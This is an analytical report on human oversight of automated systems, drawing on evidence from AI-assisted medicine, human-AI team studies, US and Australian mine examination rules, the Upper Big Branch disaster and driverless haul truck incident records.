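### Losing the skill

A person can catch a mistake only if they still know what a correct answer looks like. Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

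Colonoscopy is a good test because doctors can use AI to spot growths in the bowel and then go back to working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop is large, but the study didn't control who used the AI or when, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of it.

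Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

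The Norwegian result suggests that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely for experienced doctors, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a growth to 12 percent higher odds, while the Polish decline amounts to about 27 percent lower odds. The two studies also counted different kinds of growths. In both countries the doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout the study. Someone who stops doing the task and only supervises would probably lose more skill.

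### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

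The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI gave a result 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One research team got both results with the same experimental design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
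| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. People who are worse than the machine are likely to overrule it in the wrong cases.

This evidence, like Huq's on human backstops, counts mainly against giving a person the final say over a more accurate machine. That is because in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The experiments also usually measured accuracy, speed or quality, while a safety regulator may accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed crack.

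The headline figure also makes the overall loss look more settled than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence nevertheless shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Many of the AI systems in published experiments are also well behind current ones. But as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on tasks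 where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the results worse.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This may be because tasks that are easy to divide are also easier in other ways, but it fits Bainbridge's complaint about leaving people with only monitoring to do. Explanations from the AI were also linked to better results, which seems to conflict with the study of 457 clinicians. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that persuades people to follow a machine that is usually right will raise their average score even if it doesn't help them notice when the machine is wrong.

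People can also trust a machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors without access to a language model had a median score of 74 percent, and those with access scored only slightly higher, at 76 percent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

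### Rescues that leave no accident

People do sometimes save a failing system. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth sent false data to the flight computers, which twice pitched the aircraft's nose down. The pilots regained control and landed, although more than a hundred people were hurt.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls about possible child neglect, and staff decide which to investigate. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is generally pessimistic about human oversight but cites an evaluation which found that these staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They may have caught these errors because they had information of their own, including what the caller had said.

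*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. The flexibility that lets workers skip a step also lets them improvise when the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

Accident data will undercount such rescues, because a successful rescue often leaves no accident to record. Suppose a machine fails dangerously 100 times and its operator catches 90 of the failures. The accident file will contain only the ten failures the operator missed. Removing the operator would raise the number of accidents from ten to 100, but someone who reads only that file might conclude that the operator is useless. The Qantas flight is in the records partly because people were injured. If a mechanic notices a bad brake and parks the truck, the only trace may be a repair order.

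The same problem hides rescues by machines, such as a methane monitor that cuts the power before anything ignites. People may also remember a stop as a rescue when there would have been no accident anyway. To learn what its supervisors contribute, a company therefore has to record every intervention and investigate whether it was needed.

### Oversight as an excuse

Green's main argument goes beyond the claim that people are poor supervisors. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist on human discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues as follows:

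1. Officials justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it.
2. People can't reliably correct the algorithm's errors.
3. So the promise makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safe.
4. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green's example of the last step is a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent human corrections.

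This is a convincing objection to using a required human to excuse a bad machine, but it doesn't show that the human is worthless when the machine is good. It also doesn't show that an agency should abandon every flawed algorithm, since the officials who would decide without it make mistakes too. The agency should compare the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together under real working conditions.

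The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current oversight of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, wears down the people who do it. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. Theirs is a position paper, and these proposals are untested.

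Some evidence supports parts of it. Green accepts that making people record their own answer before they see the machine's can help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. So it seems reasonable to expect training to reduce the problem, but not to rely on it alone. Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests that giving supervisors fewer other duties would also help.

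### What a rule has to secure

The benefit of requiring a human depends heavily on whether the person really checks. In the quarry example, the machine misses 1 percent of brake faults and the person misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of faults get past both (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001).

Now suppose that the person simply accepts the machine's verdict 80 percent of the time and makes an independent check the other 20 percent. Among 100,000 defects:

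1. The machine misses 1,000.
2. The person accepts the machine's verdict on 800 of these, so all 800 get through.
3. The person checks the other 200 and misses 10 percent of them, so 20 more get through.
4. In total 820 get through, or 0.82 percent.

The person was supposed to catch 90 percent of the defects the machine missed but catches only 18 percent. This is still better than the machine alone, but a regulator who assumed that the person's errors were independent of the machine's would expect about an eighth as many missed defects as there really are.

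The mammogram experiment gives figures similar to the 80 percent above. If each radiologist either accepted the suggestion or read the image as well as they would have alone, the inexperienced ones accepted about 75 percent of the wrong suggestions and the very experienced ones about 45 percent. These estimates are rough because radiologists probably do something in between.

Hiring a better inspector hardly helps. Even one who never misses a defect when they look would let through 0.8 percent, because they look only a fifth of the time. If the original inspector accepted the machine's verdict without looking only 40 percent of the time, 0.46 percent would get through. A rule that requires a "qualified person" but doesn't make sure that the person checks therefore regulates skill, the less important factor.

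Even a diligent check can fail if the person and the machine tend to miss the same defects. If the machine misses 1 percent of defects and the person misses half of those, 0.5 percent will get through. The person needs a different source of information from the machine, such as seeing the brake itself instead of the sensor's reading.

A rule meant to catch the machine's mistakes should require the person to reach a judgement before seeing the machine's. It should also limit how many cases they handle, keep them in practice, and give them the power to stop the work. Otherwise the person may approve the machine's decisions with little review, like an insurance reviewer who approves a refusal in seconds. Research on train crews raises a partly different question, because a second person on a train may also be there to help with emergencies.

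A regulator can also test whether the checking works. A quarry could occasionally immobilize a truck, give it a visible brake fault, and have the system report that the brakes are fine. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing computer failures would make operators distrust the system, so such tests should be rare, and the quarry should tell the mechanics about each one afterwards. With 50 planted faults, a mechanic who checks independently every time and misses 10 percent should find about 45. One who accepts the system's report 80 percent of the time, and checks equally well the rest of the time, should find about nine.

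## Which mining duties must a person perform?

American mines must have someone examine the workplace for hazards every shift, whatever instruments they have installed. The rules depend on the type of mine:

| Type of mine | Who must examine it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Underground coal | A certified person | Within three hours before each eight-hour work period, and at least once during the shift |
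| Surface coal | A certified person | At least once during each shift |
| Metal and nonmetal (such as stone or salt), surface or underground | A competent person | At least once each shift, before miners start work in that place |

*Mandatory Safety Standards—Underground Coal Mines* (1970), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a *certified person* as someone certified as a mine foreman, assistant foreman or preshift examiner. The state normally issues the certificate, but the federal government can do so if the state has no certification program.

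Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a *competent person* needs abilities and experience that "fully qualify" them for the duty, but not a certificate. The mine operator decides who meets this standard, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American mines. A gold mine can therefore choose its own examiners, while a coal mine must use people the government has approved. Neither can use a machine as an examiner, because both definitions require a person.

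Even small changes to these rules can fail in court. In 2018 MSHA let metal and nonmetal mines do the examination as miners began work instead of beforehand. A federal appeals court ordered MSHA to restore the stricter rule in 2019, because the Mine Act, the main federal mine-safety law, forbids replacing a standard with a less protective one. Removing the examiner would be a larger change, so MSHA would need strong evidence to justify it.

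MSHA has little evidence of how much the examiner contributes to safety. When it introduced the stricter rule, it pointed to 122 miners who died in 110 accidents at metal and nonmetal mines between January 2010 and mid-December 2015. In 16 of those accidents, it had cited the operator for an "unwarrantable failure" to comply with the law, a more serious charge than an ordinary violation. These figures don't show how many of the deaths a better examination would have prevented.

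### A preshift examination, step by step

The examination before a shift in an underground coal mine is the most detailed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it works like this:

1. **Entering.** A certified person goes in during the three hours before the work period. Nobody except certified examiners may enter or stay underground for that period until the examination is complete.
2. **Looking.** The examiner checks the roadways, conveyor belts, working sections and other places where people will work or travel. They look for hazards and for violations of nine safety standards, which cover such things as roof support, build-ups of coal dust, and guards on moving machinery.
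3. **Testing.** The examiner tests for methane and lack of oxygen, checks that air is flowing in the right direction and in what volume, and tests the roof and walls of the working sections. They also check the emergency refuges.
4. **Marking.** The examiner leaves their initials, the date and the time at each working place. A hazardous area needs a danger sign where anyone entering would pass it, and the sign stays until someone fixes the hazard.
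5. **Withdrawing people.** If there is an imminent danger, everyone must leave the affected area except a few people, such as those needed to deal with it. Methane of 1.5 percent in a working place also requires withdrawal.
6. **Recording.** Before other workers go underground, someone must record the hazards, their locations and the gas readings at the surface. The mine foreman countersigns the record by the end of their next shift. The mine keeps it for a year and must show it to inspectors and miners' representatives.

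In metal and nonmetal mines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Examination of working places* (2019) requires the operator to tell miners promptly about any unsafe condition in their area. MSHA accepts a spoken warning or a sign that names the danger, such as a loose wire. The operator has until the end of the shift to complete the record of the examination.

### What a machine may do instead

Gas sensors can do much of the testing, and the coal regulations already let them replace a person in a few cases. Every four hours, either a certified person or an atmospheric monitoring system (a network of sensors with alarms) must test for methane in the air leaving a working section. A mine can use continuous monitors to sample the air in sealed-off areas if MSHA's district manager approves. An electric compressor needs either a person who watches it constantly or a fireproof enclosure with sensors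 that cut the power.

The preshift examination rule has no option for a machine to do the work instead of a person. The omission looks deliberate, because the drafters wrote "or by an atmospheric monitoring system" into the rule on air leaving a working section but not into the preshift rule. MSHA has also amended the preshift rule several times since then, most recently in 2012, without adding a machine option.

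The regulations require people even where they allow sensors. When a mine uses a monitoring system to meet certain requirements, an operator must be on duty at the surface whenever anyone is underground. That operator must visit every working section at least once every six months, which should help with Bainbridge's worry that people who only watch a system become less familiar with what it controls. If a fire sensor along a conveyor belt fails, the belt can keep running only if a trained person monitors the air at that spot. If the whole system fails, people must patrol the affected areas every hour. So a mine that installs sensors still needs enough trained people to take over from them at short notice.

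Drones and cameras could do some of the visual checks. Mines already use drones, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Mines are Vital to the US Economy; Drones Have Joined the Crew* shows a four-legged robot working in a mine. A camera could spot a missing machine guard or a pile of coal dust, but it would do less well at testing a roof, which miners often do by striking the rock and listening.

The coal rules make remote examination hard to defend, even with complete camera coverage, because an examiner must leave initials at each working place. The weekly examination also requires a certified person to travel certain air passages from end to end. The metal and nonmetal rule requires only that a competent person "examine each working place". A quarry operator could argue that someone who studies live drone video of a rock face is examining it. That seems reasonable if the video shows what the person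 would have seen on foot, but a court might disagree.

MSHA's 2019 guidance covers electronic records, contractors and the timing of examinations, but not drones, cameras or remote examiners, so it doesn't settle which duties a person must perform. In November 2026 MSHA issued five more final rules, which it said removed requirements that no longer applied. EHS Today's *5 Final Rules Issued for Mine Safety* (2026) lists cap lamps and diesel exhaust among their topics, but not examinations.

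In its timing guidance, MSHA says that a mine with one shift a day can't examine the site the evening before, because conditions could change overnight. The same reasoning favors sensors, since conditions can also change in the three hours after a coal examiner leaves, and a sensor would detect a rise in methane during that time. A mine could get more protection from an examiner and a sensor together than from either alone.

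The law also lets a person test a dangerous place from a safer one. While equipment runs at the coal face, a qualified person must test for methane at least every 20 minutes. That person normally uses a long probe while standing under permanent roof support. A robot that carried the detector farther would extend this practice, though a court might see the robot as replacing the person instead of as a tool.

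### How many rules stand in the way?

Several US rules forbid leaving mobile equipment unattended unless someone has parked it safely. MSHA has informally concluded that a remote operator "attends" the machine they control, according to *Eliminating Barriers for the Implementation of Automation in the Mining Industry* (2024). This is the closest thing to an official US position on remote work, and it matters a great deal for driverless trucks. The Society for Mining, Metallurgy and Exploration, a professional society, did the study for the federal institute for occupational safety research.

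SME warns that miners' groups could challenge this reading in court. In the rules for diesel equipment in underground coal mines, "attended" means that a miner is operating the machine or working within 500 feet of it and in direct line of sight. That suggests MSHA wanted somebody nearby. The definition for metal and nonmetal mines helps remote operators more because it includes continuous monitoring, but that monitoring is meant to keep intruders out. An examiner can't tell from either definition whether a camera is good enough.

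In Appendix A of the study, SME lists about 85 rules that might obstruct automation:

- 60 require a person to do something or be present.
- 6 require someone to attend the equipment.
- 8 require features such as seat belts that only a human operator needs.
- 11 cause other problems.

Adewuyi and colleagues (2026) put the total at about 98 in the journal version of the study, *Eliminating Barriers for the Implementation of Automation in the Mining Industry*.

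The list is a useful starting point, but the number 60 is unreliable. SME counted a seat-belt rule for surface vehicles at underground mines as one that requires a person, although it put similar rules in the seat-belt category. It also left out the basic shift examination for metal and nonmetal mines, which clearly requires a person. The rules also differ greatly in importance. Requiring a trained person to calibrate a methane monitor is a much smaller obstacle to automation than requiring someone to walk the mine before every shift.

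Some of these requirements survive because nobody removed them. Coal mines must still have two ways to communicate between the shaft and the hoist room, one of which may be a "speaking tube", a device that Congress required in 1891. The preshift examination is also old, but it is more likely to have been kept deliberately. It appeared in a safety code that the federal government and the United Mine Workers agreed to create in 1946, when the government was running the coal mines during a labor dispute. The committee that wrote the code had two members from the union, two from the industry and one from the government. Miners therefore have reason to see the examination as a protection they won.

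SME suggests that MSHA could redefine "person" and "attended" to keep a rule's safety purpose without always requiring someone to be there. MSHA could instead publish guidance on how the existing rules apply to automation. Guidance would be quicker, but it couldn't override a rule that clearly requires a person. A mine can also petition MSHA to modify a standard at that one site.

### Upper Big Branch

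On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. MSHA's investigators concluded that methane ignited near the machine cutting the coal and that the blast spread through coal dust across much of the mine. The company had let coal dust build up and hadn't spread enough rock dust (powdered limestone that keeps coal dust from exploding), two problems that examiners are supposed to look for.

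The required examinations failed in several ways. Data from one examiner's handheld gas detector indicated that it was off when he should have been taking readings. Other examiners reported hazards, such as conveyor belts that needed cleaning or rock dust, but managers often failed to fix them. The company recorded some hazards in an internal production book but left them out of the official examination book that inspectors could read.

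Thomas Harrah examined the mine without a valid certificate. He used a false foreman's certification number and signed more than 200 examination reports in 2008 and 2009. He had left the mine before the explosion, so there is little reason to think his examinations caused it. But he kept up the deception for about a year and a half, which shows that a certification rule achieves little if nobody checks the certificates.

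Harrah went to prison for ten months. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, got 21 months for conspiring to obstruct MSHA. He admitted falsifying examination records and warning workers underground that inspectors were coming. Hughie Stover, the security chief, got three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. He served a year in prison.

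Supporters of automation can fairly say that the law relied on people who could skip a test and write down a reading anyway. A fixed sensor takes readings without anyone having to walk to it, and it can store them where a foreman can't change them. A machine's own record exposed the examiner whose detector was off.

But a sensor can't clean a conveyor belt, and a manager who ignores an examiner can also ignore an alarm. May also admitted having someone bypass the methane monitor on a mining machine so that the machine could keep running. A union could reasonably conclude that examiners need more independence and better protection from their employers, rather than replacement. The disaster supports both conclusions, because some hazards went unrecorded and managers knew about others but did nothing.

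Skipped checks also complicate the comparison between people and machines. SME cites chemical-industry research in which people fail at routine tasks between once in 100 and once in 1,000 attempts. Those rates don't account for an examiner who never turns on the detector. If a regulator compares a new sensor with a diligent examiner, it may overestimate the protection that miners have now. It will also overestimate the protection the sensor would provide if it assumes that nobody will tamper with it.

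In 2012 MSHA began requiring examiners in underground coal mines to look for violations of the nine standards as well as for hazards. The amended Code of Federal Regulations also requires the operator to review MSHA's citations with its examiners every three months, so that they learn what they missed. The reviews should help honest examiners improve, but they do less about dishonest ones, who would be easier to catch if each detector automatically uploaded the time and place of every reading.

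### Australia's accountable offices

Australian states also require qualified people to inspect mines, but they rely more on named positions. In Queensland's coal mines the top position is the site senior executive, who is responsible for the mine's safety system. The state's Coal Mining Safety and Health Act, as passed in 1999, gave this role to the operator's most senior officer "located at or near" the mine. An executive in a nearby town could presumably qualify, but one who ran the mine from Brisbane, hundreds of kilometres away, could not.

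Queensland also requires an underground coal mine to have a manager with a first-class certificate of competency, and a surface coal mine to have open-cut examiners, who must inspect the workings and find any current problems. The executive, by contrast, has to make sure that a good system exists.

New South Wales divides the responsibility among people whom the operator nominates for "statutory functions", such as the mining engineering manager at an underground coal mine or the open-cut examiner at a surface coal mine. These people need practising certificates from the state. Whether they could work remotely seems to depend on the function. A manager can review a ventilation plan from anywhere, but an examiner who has to inspect a pit wall would need to be there unless the regulator accepted inspection by camera.

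Western Australia has required its mines to have a site senior executive since 2022, and some also need a certified underground or quarry manager. SME notes that the state's system places a much larger burden on mine managers than the American one does. The site senior executive is responsible for what happens at the mine even when the people running its machines are elsewhere. Mining companies direct driverless trucks in the Pilbara, the state's iron ore region, from control rooms in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

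An office like this makes automation easier because its holder can choose a better method without waiting for a new rule, but it also relies more on that person's judgement. If the site executive at Upper Big Branch had been as determined to keep producing coal as its managers were, a goal-based law might have given them more excuses. Queensland and New South Wales keep separate examiners for coal mines, so they don't rely on the top office alone.

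### Is the law really what stops automation?

SME held nine workshops between December 2022 and June 2024, with 146 participants. Each group discussed how much five barriers contributed to the slow automation of American mines. The barriers were regulation, economics, the readiness of the technology, companies' willingness to invest, and acceptance by workers and communities. The groups gave these shares to economics and regulation:

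| Workshop | Economics | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, mainly copper | 55% | 5% |
| Denver, mixed | 40% | 25% |
| Minnesota, mainly iron | 50% | 25% |
| Tunnelling | 35% | 15% |
| Mineral processing | 35% | 3% |
| Pennsylvania, mainly coal | 35% | 33% |
| Stone, sand and gravel | 40% | 10% |
| West Virginia, coal and MSHA | 20% | 20% |
| Nevada, mainly gold | 20% | 25% |

SME's summary says that economics was the main barrier in all but one workshop, and that regulation was a primary barrier only for coal. The table doesn't fully match this summary. Economics ranked first outright in seven of the nine workshops, but the West Virginia group gave all five barriers equal weight, and the Nevada group ranked both regulation and companies' willingness to invest above economics. Even in the Pennsylvania coal workshop, regulation ranked slightly below economics.

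Among the barriers, economics accounted for 37.9 percent, the readiness of the technology for 17.4 percent and regulation for 16.6 percent, averaged across all participants. The largest workshop covered mineral processing, where automation has been common for years. Without it, regulation's share rises to about 19 percent, still only half that of economics. These figures are the opinions of the about one in five invitees who came, and nobody measured how many projects each barrier had stopped.

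The participants' interests make the result more convincing in one respect, because such a group might be expected to exaggerate the burden of regulation. SME's members include mine operators and equipment manufacturers, and the study's collaborators included two private companies, Autonomous Correct and Predictive Compliance, as well as people from three universities. Labor representatives attended the West Virginia workshop, where they supported automation that improves safety, but workers had little voice in most of the other workshops.

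The categories also overlap, which probably hides some of the effect of regulation. Electrical equipment used near an underground coal face must be "permissible", meaning designed not to ignite gas. SME reports that MSHA's approvals take well over a year on average, and that nobody sells permissible versions of many survey instruments and handheld radios. A manufacturer that decides the coal market is too small to justify the wait will call the problem economic, even though the approval process caused part of it. The approval process may also be a bigger obstacle to an inspection drone in a coal mine than the requirement for a certified person.

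In December 2024, MSHA tried to make approval easier by accepting eight outside technical standards as alternatives to its own, but it kept the final decision. SME thinks this falls far short of what is needed, because each standard is fixed at a particular edition while the technology keeps changing. Some caution is justified, because a spark from a badly designed drone could cause the explosion that the examination is meant to prevent.

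In Appendix B, SME argues that countries with more flexible, risk-based rules can achieve better safety. It reports that American mines had about 8 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2018, compared with 3 in Western Australia. Different laws might explain part of that gap, but so might different minerals, different mining methods and luck in a single year. The only automation the appendix covers is driverless haulage, so it gives no example of a mine that safely replaced its shift examiner with a machine.

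## What happened when mines took drivers out of trucks?

Open-pit mines move ore and waste rock in trucks that can weigh 400 tonnes. *Autonomous haulage* replaces the drivers with a control system that directs the trucks while staff watch from a control room. Commercial use began in 2008, in Chile and Australia.

*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) put the world's fleet of driverless mining trucks at 1,070 in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cited a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Growth in China may have overtaken that forecast. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. The trade magazine MINE counted only 69 driverless trucks in China in 2022, so either the Chinese fleet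 has grown enormously or the earlier count missed much of it. CiDi's figure may also include vehicles other than haul trucks. Almost all detailed public records of what goes wrong come from Australia.

### How the trucks find their way

Driverless trucks depend on a map of the mine. Surveyors measure the roads, dumps and loading areas, and staff called builders turn the measurements into a virtual mine with lanes. The control system gives each truck a job and reserves a stretch of lane that other driverless trucks can't enter. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in Western Australia owned by the mining company BHP. The researchers found no cases of haul trucks failing to give way to each other after the mine switched to driverless trucks. This had been a common mistake among drivers.

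Crewed vehicles still use the same roads as the driverless trucks. Bulldozers clean up around the excavators, water carts spray the roads, and light vehicles carry supervisors and technicians. Each normally has a transmitter that sends its position to the system and a screen that shows its driver the trucks' reserved paths. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. People can also lock an area electronically to keep the trucks out, but at Jimblebar they sometimes forgot to do this, and trucks drove in.

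The trucks detect obstacles with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At Jimblebar, in 2018 or earlier, these sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a person had to clear many of the objects they detected. Newer systems may do better, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard in 2023 that detection was not effective when trucks reversed.

If a driverless truck loses contact with the network, it stops. This is usually safe, but a truck that brakes hard on a wet road can slide out of its lane. A driver can see rain and slow down, but a driverless truck relies on its traction control and on somebody setting a lower speed limit for that part of the map.

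### Room in the law

Western Australian mines could remove drivers from haul trucks without a waiver because the state's law imposed general duties to keep people safe and did not require a person to drive. American mines have had to rely on MSHA's informal view that a remote operator "attends" a truck.

The main guidance in Western Australia is a code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It contains a version of the equivalence test. A driverless operation should be at least as safe as one could reasonably expect a mine with drivers to be, even if communications fail. The code also recommends that mines:

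- keep driverless and crewed vehicles apart where possible, and consider separate roads for light vehicles
- design the system to shut down safely if part of it fails
- train everyone on site to understand the hazards
- record every change to the control system
- have emergency procedures for closing off the area and stopping the machines.

A mine can use a different method if it is at least as safe. The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, which is an odd gap now that companies are moving more of their controllers there.

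The code's legal status is unclear. The department issued it under a 1994 Act, but mine safety in the state now falls under the Work Health and Safety Act 2020. WorkSafe WA still publishes the code, but its web page, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, last updated in February 2025, refers only to the 1994 Act and its regulations. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's newer traffic code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), is formally approved under the 2020 Act, so courts can use it as evidence of what a mine should have known and done. The 2015 code still usefully describes known risks, but a mine's binding duties now come from the 2020 Act and its regulations.

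New South Wales also has a guideline on autonomous mining equipment, and in one respect it gave mines more freedom. Under the Western Australian code, mines were to submit a project management plan for approval, while New South Wales didn't even require notice. Yet by 2022 driverless trucks were common in Western Australia and rare in New South Wales. Goal-based law may have been necessary for the trucks to spread so quickly in Western Australia, but it wasn't enough. Large fleets on long-lived sites probably mattered more, which fits the view at the American workshops that economics is a bigger barrier than regulation.

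### From 590 incidents to 51

Pascoe and colleagues examined the Jimblebar mine's own incident records and reported that incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million truck hours. The figures are widely cited in favour of driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat them, and a white paper, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), describes the same fall as more than 90 percent.

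These numbers don't compare trucks with drivers to trucks without them. They are the rates for all of the mine's haul trucks in the 2014 and 2018 financial years, at the start and end of the changeover. The same study also compared the two kinds of truck directly, and found a much smaller difference:

| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
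| Most common type | Injury to the driver (136) | Truck left its lane (190) |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |

The driverless trucks' rate was about 11 percent lower, not 90 percent.

The study's yearly figures also conflict with its averages. The yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but the average for the whole period was 921. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so either there is a mistake or the two calculations used different incidents or hours. A regulator should therefore not rely on the 90 percent fall.

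The 11 percent difference isn't a good measure of safety either, because the two kinds of truck had such different incidents. In 135 of the 432 driverless incidents, the system detected a possible collision. A computer can record all of these, while a driver who brakes in time may not tell anyone. This probably makes driverless trucks look worse than they are. But Pascoe and colleagues found that the mine had filed many driverless incidents under financial losses instead of safety, so a search of only the safety records would have missed them. A collision between two driverless trucks costs money and hurts nobody, but the same failure could kill someone if the other vehicle had a driver.

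Based on the study's totals, drivers suffered about 233 injuries per million hours, mostly to the back, shoulders and neck, compared with about 6 among technicians who worked on driverless trucks. This large benefit comes from having nobody in the truck. However, the study has no category for injuries to people in other vehicles, whom a driverless truck is most likely to hurt.

Mining companies report large reductions in collisions too. BHP told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75 percent fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. According to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, BHP was speeding up its plans to automate other mines. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites. Both companies compared different mines, which may have different roads, traffic and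 managers. Companies also count different things. Jimblebar's 135 possible collisions equal about 270 per million driverless hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's driverless rate.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the collision risk appears to be about ten times lower with driverless trucks. The risk probably is lower, since several sources point to a reduction, but estimates of its size rest mostly on companies' own figures.

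### The people still in the pit

In August 2014 a driverless truck hit a water cart at Jimblebar. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a controller on the night shift sent the truck around a loop to reach an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver had a screen that showed the truck's path but didn't realise in time that the truck would turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the water cart, and it couldn't stop in time. The water cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

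Every part of the truck may have worked as designed. The problem arose because the mine had changed the virtual road but not the real one. A truck driver might have seen the water cart's lights and waited, although drivers collide with other vehicles too.

Several later incidents happened when a truck started moving again after a stop:

- **Christmas Creek, February 2019.** A driverless truck at this Western Australian iron ore mine stopped when it lost its connection. After the connection returned, it reversed into a parked driverless truck. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek* reports that the owner, Fortescue, insisted that the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, and think that some kind of communication error clearly occurred. Nobody was hurt.
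- **A Western Australian open pit, December 2019.** Two trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed, and two workers went to recover them by hand. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes how the trucks drove forward as the workers tried to board. Light vehicles nearby had kept the trucks from setting off again, and when staff deactivated those vehicles in the system, the trucks were free to go. Nothing on the trucks detected the people.
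- **Goonyella, Queensland.** An excavator operator left the cab during a loss of communications at this coal mine. Mining Monthly reports that the connection came back while the operator was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator. The mining union said it was "very concerned".

So when something fails, a truck needs to stop, and the people nearby need to know whether it has shut down or is only waiting. In the December 2019 case, lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the workers didn't notice them. The invented trucks that recognised only tagged helmets had a similar fault, since they too responded to a signal that usually accompanies a person instead of to the person.

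In the state regulator's records of 53 incidents involving driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 18 in which a crewed vehicle entered a truck's reserved path. Seven of these 18 ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. One of those ten happened at Jimblebar in March 2019, when two driverless trucks slid into each other. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that they were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h and that nobody was hurt.

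In one of the 53 incidents, in 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck as it climbed out of a pit, and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest counting this as a serious incident that automation avoided.

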